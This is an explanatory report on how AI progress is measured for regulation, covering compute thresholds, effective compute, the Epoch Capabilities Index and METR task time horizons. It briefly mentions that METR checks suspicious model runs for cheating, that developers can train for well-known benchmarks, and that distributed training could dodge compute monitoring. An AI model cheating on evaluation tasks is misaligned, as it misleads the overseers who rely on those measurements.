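| Ho and colleagues, pretraining only | 3 | 1.5 to 64 |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 3 | 2 to 40 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, main method | 6 | 2 to 50 |
| Scher | 20 | 2 to 200 |
| Best guess of the Epoch AI article's author | 10 | 2 to 50 |

The last two ranges are 80% intervals and the others are 95% intervals. At a factor of 2 a year, a 10^25 run could match the ability of the 1.8 × 10^25 model after ten months. This would take three months at a factor of 10 a year and less than two months at a factor of 50.

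*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares three estimates of algorithmic progress that agree more closely, at a factor of roughly 3 to 4 a year: one from Epoch AI, one from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and one from *The Price of Progress* (2025). The last is based on the falling price of running models rather than the compute needed to train them, so its agreement with the other two is weaker support than it looks.

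The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* measures how quickly later models reach an ability that has already been achieved, and gets a factor of 16 to 60. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, studies risks from advanced AI.) In a discussion of the paper on the forum LessWrong, a commenter objected that two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, drive the result. The commenter argued that their developers had used enormous amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so later models could easily improve on them.

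That is a good objection if the aim is to measure the progress of the best methods. A regulator also needs to know how soon a smaller company could match a dangerous model, which depends partly on how much compute the first version wasted.

The gain may also depend on the size of the run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If this pattern continues at larger scales, much of the measured progress comes from using a few old inventions in ever larger runs. But the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, so applying the results to modern models requires a very long extrapolation. Epoch AI thinks better training data also explains much of the improvement.

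### Effective compute

Effective compute is an attempt to put better methods and larger runs on one scale. It is the amount of compute that an older method would have needed to match a new model. A developer can estimate it in four steps:

1. Choose a reference method and a test.
2. Train several models of increasing size with that method, and plot their scores against compute to get a scaling curve.
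3. Give the new model the same test.
4. Find the point on the curve with the new model's score, and read off the compute.

Suppose last year's method gains 10 percentage points on a coding test for each tenfold increase in compute, and reached 50% at 10^25 FLOP. The new model was trained with 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP and scores 58%. The old method would have needed 10^0.8, or about 6.3, times as much compute to reach 58%. The new model's effective compute is therefore 6.3 × 10^25 FLOP. Dividing this by the 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP it actually used shows that the new method is 3.5 times as efficient.

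The estimate of effective compute can change with the test used. On a science test, the old method might gain 20 points per tenfold increase in training compute and have reached 30% at 10^25 FLOP. If the new model scores 40%, its effective compute is 10^0.5, or about 3.2, times the old model's. That would have fallen short of Anthropic's former fourfold trigger for a full round of tests, which the coding result would have met.

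In June 2024, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 64% of the problems in an internal coding evaluation, compared with 38% for Claude 3 Opus, but the company found that the new model had not reached the threshold of a fourfold increase in effective compute.

Estimates of effective compute depend on the reference models as much as on the test. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimated annual efficiency gains from the slopes of two families of Meta models, and found a factor of 5 with the first Llama family and 4 with Llama 2. The 95% range for Llama 2 ran from 1, which would mean no gain, to 10.

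Two companies that both report a fourfold increase in effective compute may mean different things, because each uses its own starting model, test and curve. An outsider would need access to all three to check a company's figure. Heim and Koessler consider effective compute useful inside a company but advise regulators not to use it yet. They suggest that an agreed basket of benchmarks could eventually make it something like GDP per capita for AI.

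Distillation also complicates these measures because a student model can get a high score with little compute. This looks like a huge gain in efficiency, but the method only works if someone has already trained the teacher model. It would not let a developer at the frontier train a stronger model than any that exists.

### The dispute over thresholds

In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, the computer scientist Sara Hooker (2024) called the compute thresholds of the time "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". No government had explained why it chose 10^25 or 10^26, and researchers had a poor record of predicting which abilities would appear at which scale. Many small models were outperforming much larger ones. Under the thresholds, two models trained with equal compute would also count as equally risky, even if only one had received safety training.

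A US executive order, since revoked, set a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological data. One model exceeded it sixfold without seeming any more dangerous than its predecessors. A developer could avoid the threshold by keeping biological data below half of the training data.

Hooker's examples of small models beating large ones are weaker evidence against training compute as a measure than they appear, because she compares numbers of parameters. A smaller model can take more compute to train, as the Commission's examples show. Hooker's broader point about changing methods does not depend on her comparisons of model size.

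Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker had misjudged what a threshold is for. They agree that compute is a crude proxy for risk. They would use it to decide who must notify the government and test their models, and then use the test results, not compute, to decide which safeguards a model needs. Capability tests cannot replace compute in the first decision, because they require an existing model and take a lot of work.

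The two sides are closer than their language suggests. Hooker wants a threshold that moves with each year's models, combined with other measures of performance. Heim and Koessler also discuss moving thresholds and would add capability tests. They still disagree about how often a first filter based on compute would miss a dangerous model. Such misses matter more than false alarms, which make a developer do some unnecessary testing.

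Later evidence shows that a compute threshold can miss capable models. DeepSeek-V3 took 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, according to figures in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026). DeepSeek then used about a fifth as much again for the reinforcement learning that turned it into a reasoning model, bringing the total to about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. The resulting model nearly matched o1 within months of o1's release, using less than half the compute of the EU's threshold. The Commission can still designate such a model individually, but the threshold would not have captured it automatically.

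Heim and Koessler were also wrong about post-training, at least for later models. In 2024 they advised regulators to count only pretraining compute, since fine-tuning usually added about 1%. A year later, Erben and co-authors, including Heim, recommended counting all compute that directly updates the model unless there is a clear reason to exclude it. They acknowledged that they probably would not have foreseen the shift a year earlier.

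Erben and colleagues still favour using a threshold to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They recommend raising the EU's threshold to 10^26 FLOP and reviewing it twice a year. Workload is a concern because *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast that 165 models would exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, including 81 that would exceed 10^26.

A training compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP is meant to identify the most advanced models, but it would probably have excluded OpenAI's flagship, GPT-5, which Epoch AI estimates was trained with 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

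The evidence favours keeping Heim and Koessler's limited use of compute rather than abandoning it, but changing it so that low compute does not exempt a model from testing. High compute is a good reason to test a model, but regulators also need a way to include capable models that fall below the threshold. They also need something other than compute to decide when an updated model is due for new tests, because post-training can transform a model while barely changing its total compute.

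### What an outsider can check

Like the transistor count that foundries check under US export rules, training compute is easier for an outsider to verify than performance. A cloud company can see how many chips a customer rented and for how long, but not what the resulting model can do.

A cloud company may not know how efficiently its chips ran during a training run, but it can calculate an upper limit on the compute used by assuming that they always ran at full speed. For 10,000 H100s over 53 days, that limit is about 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP. If the limit is below the legal threshold, the actual compute must be too. Similarly, a foundry can clear a chip by showing that even an overestimate of its transistor count is below the threshold.

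The foundry is in a better position because the whole chip passes through its factory, whereas a developer can train in its own data centres or divide the work among several cloud companies. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that all the jurisdictions it examined rely on figures that developers report and have no independent technical means of checking them.

Developers might also spread a run across many small sites. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* simulated clusters each too small to fall under a proposed monitoring scheme and found that 101 of them could together match GPT-4's training compute. With ordinary connections of 100 megabits per second, a run of 10^25 FLOP would cost about three times as much as at a single site, which a well-funded developer could afford.

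Erben and colleagues suggest investigating models that perform unusually well for their reported compute. This could expose a developer that had greatly underreported its compute. But if algorithms may be getting anywhere from 2 to 50 times more efficient each year, a regulator would struggle to tell whether a developer had underreported its compute or found a better algorithm.

The export rule's transistor limit rises on a set schedule, but it is unclear whether the training compute threshold should rise or fall over time. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, while cheaper chips and the growing number of large training runs are reasons to raise it.

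## How capability indexes put models on one scale

A capability index places models on one scale using their benchmark scores rather than their training compute, so better training methods, distillation and longer reasoning can raise a model's score. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is the best documented of these indexes.

### Why one benchmark is not enough

A benchmark can separate two models only if at least one of them gets some of the questions right and some wrong. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives the example of GPT-2, which was much more capable than the original GPT, although both would score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Similarly, o3 is stronger than o1, but both would get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, an older test of common sense. The floor can be higher than 0%, since random guessing earns about 25% on a multiple-choice test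 with four options, and the ceiling can be lower than 100% if the answer key contains mistakes.

Benchmark scores now rise from very low to nearly perfect very quickly. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, scored below 10% on Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath. Claude Fable 5 scored 88% the following June, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. In September, OpenAI reported 98% for GPT-6 Astra, which left the test almost no room to show further progress, as had happened with MMLU and HumanEval. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* concluded that AI progress was outpacing the evaluations built to measure it.

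### From test scores to a common scale

Exam designers face a similar problem when students take different versions of a test. They use item response theory, statistical methods that estimate each person's ability and each question's difficulty at the same time. In a common form, the chance that a person answers a question correctly depends on the gap between the person's ability and the question's difficulty, and on how sharply the question separates stronger people from weaker ones.

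*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which Epoch AI staff wrote with researchers at Google DeepMind, applies the same formula to whole benchmarks:

expected score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. The function σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e<sup>−x</sup>) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. If a model's capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, the expected score is 50%. With a slope of 1, the formula gives:

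| C − D | Expected score | Percentage points gained from one more unit of capability |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | 2% | 3 |
| 0 | 50% | 23 |
| 1 | 73% | 15 |
| 2 | 88% | 7 |
| 4 | 98% | 1 |

A saturated test cannot separate strong models because one more unit of capability adds 23 points to a score in the middle of the scale, but only about one point to a score of 98%. On a test with 100 questions, chance alone typically moves a score of 98% by 1.4 points, so the one-point gain could not be distinguished from chance.

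The slope determines how wide a range of models a benchmark can separate. To score 88%, a model must be one unit above the benchmark's difficulty if α is 2, and four units above if α is 0.5. A steep benchmark measures small differences well, but models saturate it sooner.

### How overlapping tests connect models

Suppose that two tests both have a slope of 1 and that the easy one has a difficulty of 0. Three models take them, but only model Q takes both:

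| Model | Easy test | Hard test | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 73% | – | 1 |
| Q | 88% | 27% | 2 |
| R | – | 73% | 4 |

The scores on the easy test put P at 1 and Q at 2. Q's score of 27% on the hard test puts it one unit below that test's difficulty, so the difficulty is 3. R is one unit above that difficulty, at 4. P and R never took the same test, but the scale places R three units above P, and the formula predicts that R would score 98% on the easy test.

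The comparison between P and R depends entirely on Q. If Q had scored 12% on the hard test instead of 27%, the test's difficulty would be 4 and R's capability would be 5. A real index needs many links like Q so that one unreliable score does not shift the capability estimates of every model connected through it.

The paper used 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the 6,802 possible model-benchmark pairs. A program started with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1. It then adjusted them all together to minimize the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty for extreme values. This usually takes a few seconds. The paper included only models with results on at least four benchmarks, a minimum Epoch AI still uses.

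The formula predicts scores well where there is plenty of data. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, it accounts for 81% of the variation on average. The newest benchmarks are harder to place because nearly every model fails them, and according to the paper, its estimates of their difficulty may be too high.

### Anchor models

The formula does not determine where the scale starts or how large a unit is. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty would leave the predicted scores unchanged, and so would doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope. The researchers set both the starting point and the unit by giving WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, which put Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 1.81 and GPT-5 at 2.65.

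For the public index, Epoch AI stretched the gap of 0.84 between these two anchor models to 20 points, from 130 to 150. One unit on the paper's scale is therefore worth about 24 ECI points:

ECI = 130 + 20 × (C − 1.81) ÷ 0.84

GPT-4's capability of 1.60 converts to an index score of 125, close to the 126.2 in Epoch AI's September 2026 data. The two anchors set the index's scale, as the freezing and boiling points of water do for Celsius. GPT-5's score is 15% higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, but this doesn't mean GPT-5 is 15% more capable, just as water at 23 degrees is not 15% hotter than water at 20.

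An anchor must specify a model's configuration as well as its name. Epoch AI originally described the upper anchor as GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort, but a later edition of its data gives the score of 150 to GPT-5 at high effort. If the two settings differ in capability, switching between them would stretch or shrink the whole scale.

### What happens to old scores

Epoch AI recalculates all the scores together when it adds models or test results. A model's score can therefore change even though nobody has altered or retested the model. The table compares an edition from around the end of 2025 with Epoch AI's data of 1 September 2026:

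| Model | Earlier edition | September 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 153.99 | 153.06 | −0.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 152.03 | 153.31 | +1.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 140.45 | 142.99 | +2.5 |
| Llama 3-70B | 119.12 | 122.56 | +3.4 |
| GPT-5 (anchor) | 150.00 | 150.00 | 0 |

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 switched order between editions of the index. Of the two, a law that applied to models scoring at least 153.2 would have covered only Gemini 3 Pro under the earlier edition and only GPT-5.2 under the later one.

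The anchor models' scores are fixed, so new evidence about either anchor changes the other models' scores instead. Suppose new tests widened GPT-5's estimated lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet by a tenth. GPT-5 would still score 150, but a model at 160 would fall to about 157 even though its own estimated capability had not changed.

Government statisticians have a similar problem with price indexes, because the goods that people buy keep changing. They use two techniques that are easy to confuse:

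- Re-basing means choosing a new reference year and setting it to 100. If an index stands at 100, 110 and 121 in three successive years, dividing by 1.21 turns these figures into 83, 91 and 100. Prices still rise by 10% a year.
- Chain-linking means joining an old basket of goods to a new one. Statisticians price both baskets in the same year and connect the two series there. If the old basket rises by 10% in the first year and the new one by 5% in the second, the index goes from 100 to 110 to 115.5, and the earlier figures stay as published.

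Setting the ECI's anchors to 100 and 200 would be a harmless form of re-basing, because the models would keep their order and the gaps between them would keep their relative sizes. Adding benchmarks is different because Epoch AI then recalculates earlier scores, whereas re-basing only rescales them.

An index maker could instead chain-link scores by testing a group of current models on both the old and new benchmarks and converting the new results to the old scale. Published scores would stay the same, but an error in one link would affect every later score. Recalculation is better for studying long trends because it uses all the evidence. A legal threshold would need a dated edition of the index, much as the US export rule relies on the 2016 edition of a chart of chip nodes.

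### Forecasts and algorithmic progress

The paper found that record-setting models improved by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% range of 0.45 to 0.67. This is about 13 ECI points a year, nearly the same as the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Extending this trend in a straight line gave a capability of about 4.4 in October 2028. The paper translated this into the ability to do tasks that take people about 17 weeks, with a range of 2.6 to 30 weeks. It described the forecast as naive because a straight line does not account for what causes the progress.

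Progress since then has been faster than the forecast. Claude Fable 5.2's score of 174 corresponds to about 3.66 on the paper's scale. If models had improved at the forecast rate of 0.55 units a year after GPT-5 in August 2025, they would have reached that level around June 2027, seven months after Anthropic released Fable 5.2.

The researchers also used the capability scores to estimate how quickly training methods improve, with this formula:

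C = k × ln(F) + b

F is training compute, k is the benefit of using more compute, and b is the quality of the training method. The estimate of k comes from three families of Meta's Llama models, each with four sizes and a single training method. The average k was 0.168, so ten times as much compute adds 0.168 × ln(10), or 0.39 units, which is about nine ECI points.

With k fixed, the researchers could calculate b for each leading model, and they found that b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e<sup>0.297 ÷ 0.168</sup>, or about six, each year. Better methods alone would have added about 0.3 units a year, more than half the total improvement.

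The weak point in the estimate is k, which was only 0.12 for the Llama 3.1 family. That value raises the estimate to a factor of 20 a year, with a range of 7 to 50. The researchers were suspicious of this result but had no good reason to exclude it.

### How soon an index could reveal an acceleration

If AI systems began to speed up AI research, an index might show the speedup as a steeper line. To find out how long detection would take, the researchers generated artificial benchmark scores for a world in which capability suddenly began rising twice as fast. Their program used only these scores to estimate the models' capabilities. It then fitted a line with one bend and raised an alarm if the slope had increased enough.

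With a moderate amount of noise in the data, the program detected the change two to three months after it began. Increasing the noise from half the normal level to four times that level made detection about four times slower on average.

The program also raised false alarms in 38% of the simulations without acceleration, and in as many as 54% under some conditions. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 10% chance that progress has doubled in speed, and that the program always detects a real doubling. After an alarm, that chance rises to 0.10 ÷ (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.38), or about 23%. The regulator would have reason to investigate but not enough evidence to conclude that progress has accelerated, and the paper likewise recommends using alarms as a prompt for investigation.

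In the real data, the program placed the bend in April 2024. The slope rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year, a factor of 1.95, just below the alarm threshold of 2. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* reports growth of about 8 ECI points a year before that month and 15 afterwards. OpenAI released its first reasoning models five months after the bend, so they may not be the whole explanation, although the estimated date is uncertain.

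In November 2026, METR used a version of the ECI to assess whether progress at Anthropic had accelerated. According to Globaia, the version was Anthropic's own, and METR found a faster trend than Anthropic had published, mainly because METR included newer, unreleased models. The reference page *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes Anthropic's version as a mixture of internal and external benchmarks. Outsiders cannot recalculate such an index without the internal results.

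### The index in late 2026

Epoch AI publishes a 90% interval with each score, except for the anchors:

| Model | Release | ECI on 1 September 2026 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | February 2023 | 96.0 | 85.6 to 103.4 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8 to 130.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | anchor |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | anchor |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 149.6 | 148.6 to 150.8 |
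| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 157.3 | 154.7 to 159.7 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0 to 164.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 |

The intervals are narrow near GPT-5 and wider further away, partly because the anchors fix the scale at only two places. GPT-5.1's interval spans just over two points, while Claude Fable 5's spans more than six.

The wide intervals also make the order of the leading models uncertain. ProPakistani reported in June that Claude Fable 5 had set a record of 161, one point ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro. By September both scores had risen slightly and the lead was 0.8 points, but their intervals overlapped almost completely.

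Epoch AI's trend line reaches 168.8 on 3 December 2026, with a 90% range of 165 to 175. Nearly all of that range lies below the record that Claude Fable 5.2 set in November. Epoch AI fitted the line to models released up to June, and the line may now be too shallow. One exceptional model does not establish this, but a second model above the line would make it much more likely.

### Is one number enough?

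The ECI treats capability as a single quantity, but models have different strengths. The paper found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, the test of real programming problems, while Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, a test that includes images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse.

Greg Burnham of Epoch AI looked for such patterns with principal components analysis, which finds the few underlying factors that best explain a large set of scores. He found that two factors explained most of the variation. The first was close to what the ECI measures. He called the second "Claudiness" because it combined strong coding with weak vision and mathematics, a profile common among Claude models.

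Comparing models with people makes the problem worse. Most people do very well on abstract visual puzzles but barely better than chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models do the opposite. No single scale can rank people and models correctly on both.

The extended August 2026 version of the index scores models on four skills: fluid intelligence (mostly abstract puzzles), scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic work (long tasks with many steps), and the kind of question answering found in older tests. It also scores groups of people, from average adults to committees of experts. Its Bayesian method gives a range of plausible values for each skill. The best models placed above every human group in scientific knowledge and reasoning, but below the human experts in fluid intelligence.

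The four-skill version predicted missing scores much better than a single scale, but it needed many more assumptions. Only 6% of the possible results were available, and repeated runs found different sets of skills. The researchers got a consistent set only after they assumed that experts were at least as good as generalists at everything and that new models usually improved on their predecessors. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently from the other six.

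A single number is therefore a reasonable summary of general progress but a poor guide to any particular danger. It would be a better summary if testers filled in the missing results so that it could cover more skills. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model can get a low ECI even if it is very capable in its own field, so a model built for hacking could look harmless. Separate indexes for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity partly address this problem. The cybersecurity index includes tests that the general index leaves out.

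### Which tests, and which models took them

The choice of benchmarks can determine whether progress appears to have accelerated. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizons, an index of mathematics benchmarks and an index built from WeirdML, a programming test. Progress sped up on the first three when reasoning models arrived, but its pace did not change on the WeirdML index.

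WeirdML gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, unlike the conditions developers have recently trained models for. It also had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a real acceleration might have been hard to detect. But the first three measures concentrate on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning works well. Epoch AI concedes that progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

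The method also has no neutral way to weight benchmarks. If Epoch AI split one benchmark into two halves of equal difficulty, that benchmark would count about twice as much, even though the questions and answers were the same. Fitting the formula to individual questions would avoid this, and Epoch AI did so for its mathematics index. But only average scores are published for many benchmarks, so a general index fitted this way would have to exclude those benchmarks.

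Coverage is uneven too. Qwen3-Max, from the Chinese company Alibaba, scores 143.8, with a 17-point interval from 140.5 to 157.8. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out the same week, and its interval is only three points wide. The anchors cannot explain this difference in width, because the two models' scores are only three points apart. Qwen3-Max probably has fewer useful results, or results that disagree.

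Developers also choose which of their own scores to publish. Epoch AI tries to balance this by running its own tests and collecting results from independent leaderboards, which publish bad scores as well as good ones. Its outside sources use different test software, however, so some differences between models come from the testing. (Developers can also train specifically for well-known benchmarks, which raises a model's ECI more than its usefulness.)

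### Are the steps equal?

Epoch AI intends a 10-point gain to be equally impressive anywhere on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that this equality comes from assumptions in the index's statistical model. It compares the ECI to IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 is not really the same increase in intelligence as the step from 115 to 130.

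The objection is correct about the scale. The formula assumes a particular S-curve, and a different curve could stretch some parts of the scale and compress others. If the upper end were stretched, steady progress would look like acceleration. The case for a real acceleration in 2024 is stronger because METR's time horizons, which do not depend on the ECI's formula, also began to grow faster that year.

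Equal gains on the index can also have unequal practical effects. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, a gain of 5 points roughly matched a doubling of the time horizon. At that rate, a gain of 10 points would mean tasks four times as long, and 20 points would mean tasks 16 times as long. An employer might notice little change from one 5-point gain but a large change from the next if it let a model finish a whole job without help.

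### A weighted average with version numbers of its own

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index works more like a final grade in a school course. Artificial Analysis gives each model nine tests and takes a weighted average, with knowledge work, coding, science and general ability each counting for 25%. According to Raschka (2026), Mistral Large 4 scored 40.6, 18.9, 13.0 and 31.7 in these categories. The average is about 26, which matches the model's published total.

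The result is easier to explain than an ECI score because it requires no estimates of difficulty, but the weights are still a matter of judgement. For example, 5% of the score depends on how rarely a model gives a wrong answer when it does not know the right one, so a model can gain up to five points by guessing less, without learning anything new.

A weighted average also has a ceiling, so Artificial Analysis has to replace tests as models master them. Moving to version 4.0 in January 2026 cut the top scores from 73 to 50 or below, according to VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index*. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, because the best models had saturated it. The company issued nine versions of the index in 2026. By version 5.0, in October, every test was either new since the end of August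 or a new edition of an older test.

These changes make scores from different months misleading to compare:

| Date | Index version | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026, at launch | 4.0 | Claude Fable 5 | 64.9 |
| 16 June 2026 | 4.1 | Claude Fable 5 | 60 |
| 1 September 2026 | 4.1.1 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 66 |
| Later in 2026 | probably 5.0 or 5.0.1 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 50 |
| November 2026 | 5.0 or 5.0.1 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 65 |

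The first score comes from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much for 5.7 percent more* and the second from Artificial Analysis (2026). Claude Fable 5's score fell by almost five points within about a week because the tests changed. Its lead over GPT-5.5 stayed at about five points, so the change lowered both models' scores by a similar amount.

Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1* now gives that model a score of 50, which suggests that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 65 at its launch, is about 15 points better on the same tests. The ECI also shows a large gain between the two. Comparing only their launch scores would make 5.2 look slightly worse, because 5.1 scored 66 at its launch.

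Scores from the same version of an index are comparable. In November, Artificial Analysis gave Meta's Muse Wonder 44 and its cheaper Muse Ember 36, which put them 21 and 29 points behind Claude Fable 5.2. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.3* gives Meta's previous model 37, one point above Ember. DeepSeek V4 Pro also scored 44 in June, but on version 4.1. That does not make it equal to Muse Wonder, which was scored on a different and harder set of tests.

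Artificial Analysis could connect its versions by running a group of older models on each new set of tests, but only 15 of the 110 models in Raschka's gallery had a version 5.0 score in early November. The Artificial Analysis index is therefore most useful to a buyer choosing among current models. The ECI is better for measuring progress over several years, because its scores do not fall whenever the tests get harder.

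## Task time horizons and tests for specific dangers

A score of 174 on a capability index means nothing to someone who doesn't know the scale, but some other measures use units that people already understand. METR states its time horizons in hours of human work, and government testers report how often a model took over a simulated computer network.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR first finds out how long each task takes a person. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the tasks as quickly as they can. These professionals have about five years of experience on average. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If three people succeed in 30, 60 and 120 minutes, METR multiplies the times and takes the cube root, which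 gives 60 minutes. The ordinary average, 70 minutes, would give more weight to the slowest person. For tasks without a reliable human time, METR uses an expert's estimate or the time from a trial run.

METR then connects the model to a harness with suitable tools and runs it six times on each task. Each run passes or fails, and staff check suspicious runs for cheating.

Finally, METR fits a curve that relates the model's success rate to the length of the task. METR (2026) gives the formula:

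chance of success = σ(β × (ln h − ln t))

Here t is the task's length, and σ is the same S-shaped function that the Epoch Capabilities Index uses. A program finds the values of h and β that best match the model's results. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope, β, determines how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% time horizon is h × (1/4)<sup>1/β</sup>.

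Suppose two invented models, Elm and Fir, both have a 50% time horizon of one hour, but Elm's slope is 1 and Fir's is 2:

| Task length | Elm's chance of success | Fir's chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 94% | over 99% |
| 15 minutes | 80% | 94% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 20% | 6% |
| 16 hours | 6% | under 1% |

Elm's 80% time horizon is 15 minutes and Fir's is 30. Fir is the better choice for short tasks that must succeed, while Elm is more likely to finish a long one. For real models, the two horizons can be far apart. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours but an 80% horizon of only about 70 minutes.

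A time horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works on them. Models usually finish several times faster. The model has an even chance of success at that length on average, not on every task. GPT-5, for example, has a time horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

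### From seconds to a working week

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the method. It combined RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems, with a broader collection called HCAST and 66 new short tasks. It found that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. The revised paper estimates o3's time horizon at around 110 minutes. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives the possible faster rate as a doubling every four months.

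People soon began to cite the chart routinely in arguments about the future of AI. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 forecast, as calling the chart "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs".

METR later expanded the set to 228 tasks, but none was longer than 30 hours, and models were soon close to that limit. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for the 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the longest time horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, with an 80% chance that it would be below 40. Less than two months later, she considered the forecast much too conservative. The forecast specified hours and a date, so nobody had to argue about which model it referred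 to.

When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. If a model passes nearly every task, there are almost no failures to fit a curve to, so the estimate depends mostly on the curve's assumed shape.

METR's longer-term answer was to add harder tasks. It published new results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The new set includes more open-ended work and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the old ones (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing a story in The Information, reports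 that GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate the time horizon grows about tenfold in a year, compared with about 3.3-fold if it doubles every seven months.

### How far one number can move

In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its calculation that had made every curve slightly too shallow. The correction lowered the 50% time horizons of recent models by up to 20%. METR then tried other reasonable changes to see how much they mattered for Claude Opus 4.6:

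| Change to the analysis | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| None (the published method) | 12 hours |
| Count every run on tasks under 15 minutes as a success | 9 hours |
| Treat every task longer than 8 hours as an 8-hour task | 10 to 11 hours |
| Adjust for errors in the human times | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Leave out tasks that are publicly available | 7 hours 11 minutes |

Oddly, the first change gives the model credit for extra successes but shortens its 50% time horizon by three hours. The formula predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few careless failures there make the fitted curve flatter, and a flatter curve falls to 50% at a longer task length. Without those failures, the curve is steeper. The 80% time horizon moves in the direction most people would expect and almost doubles.

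Leaving out the public tasks changes the estimate because of five RE-Bench problems. Opus 4.6 solved one of them in every run, for example, while Opus 4.5 never solved it. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised the RE-Bench ones. METR attributes the change to having so few long tasks that a handful can have a large effect. All the alternative values are well inside the published interval.

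The human times are another source of error. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts are within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates are within a factor of four. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried this uncertainty through the whole calculation. A consistent error as large as the typical difference between people would move every time horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting the people who failed would raise them by 28 to 47%. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. Doubling all the human times, for example, would double all the time horizons but leave their growth rate unchanged. The trend could still be biased if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, which ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check.

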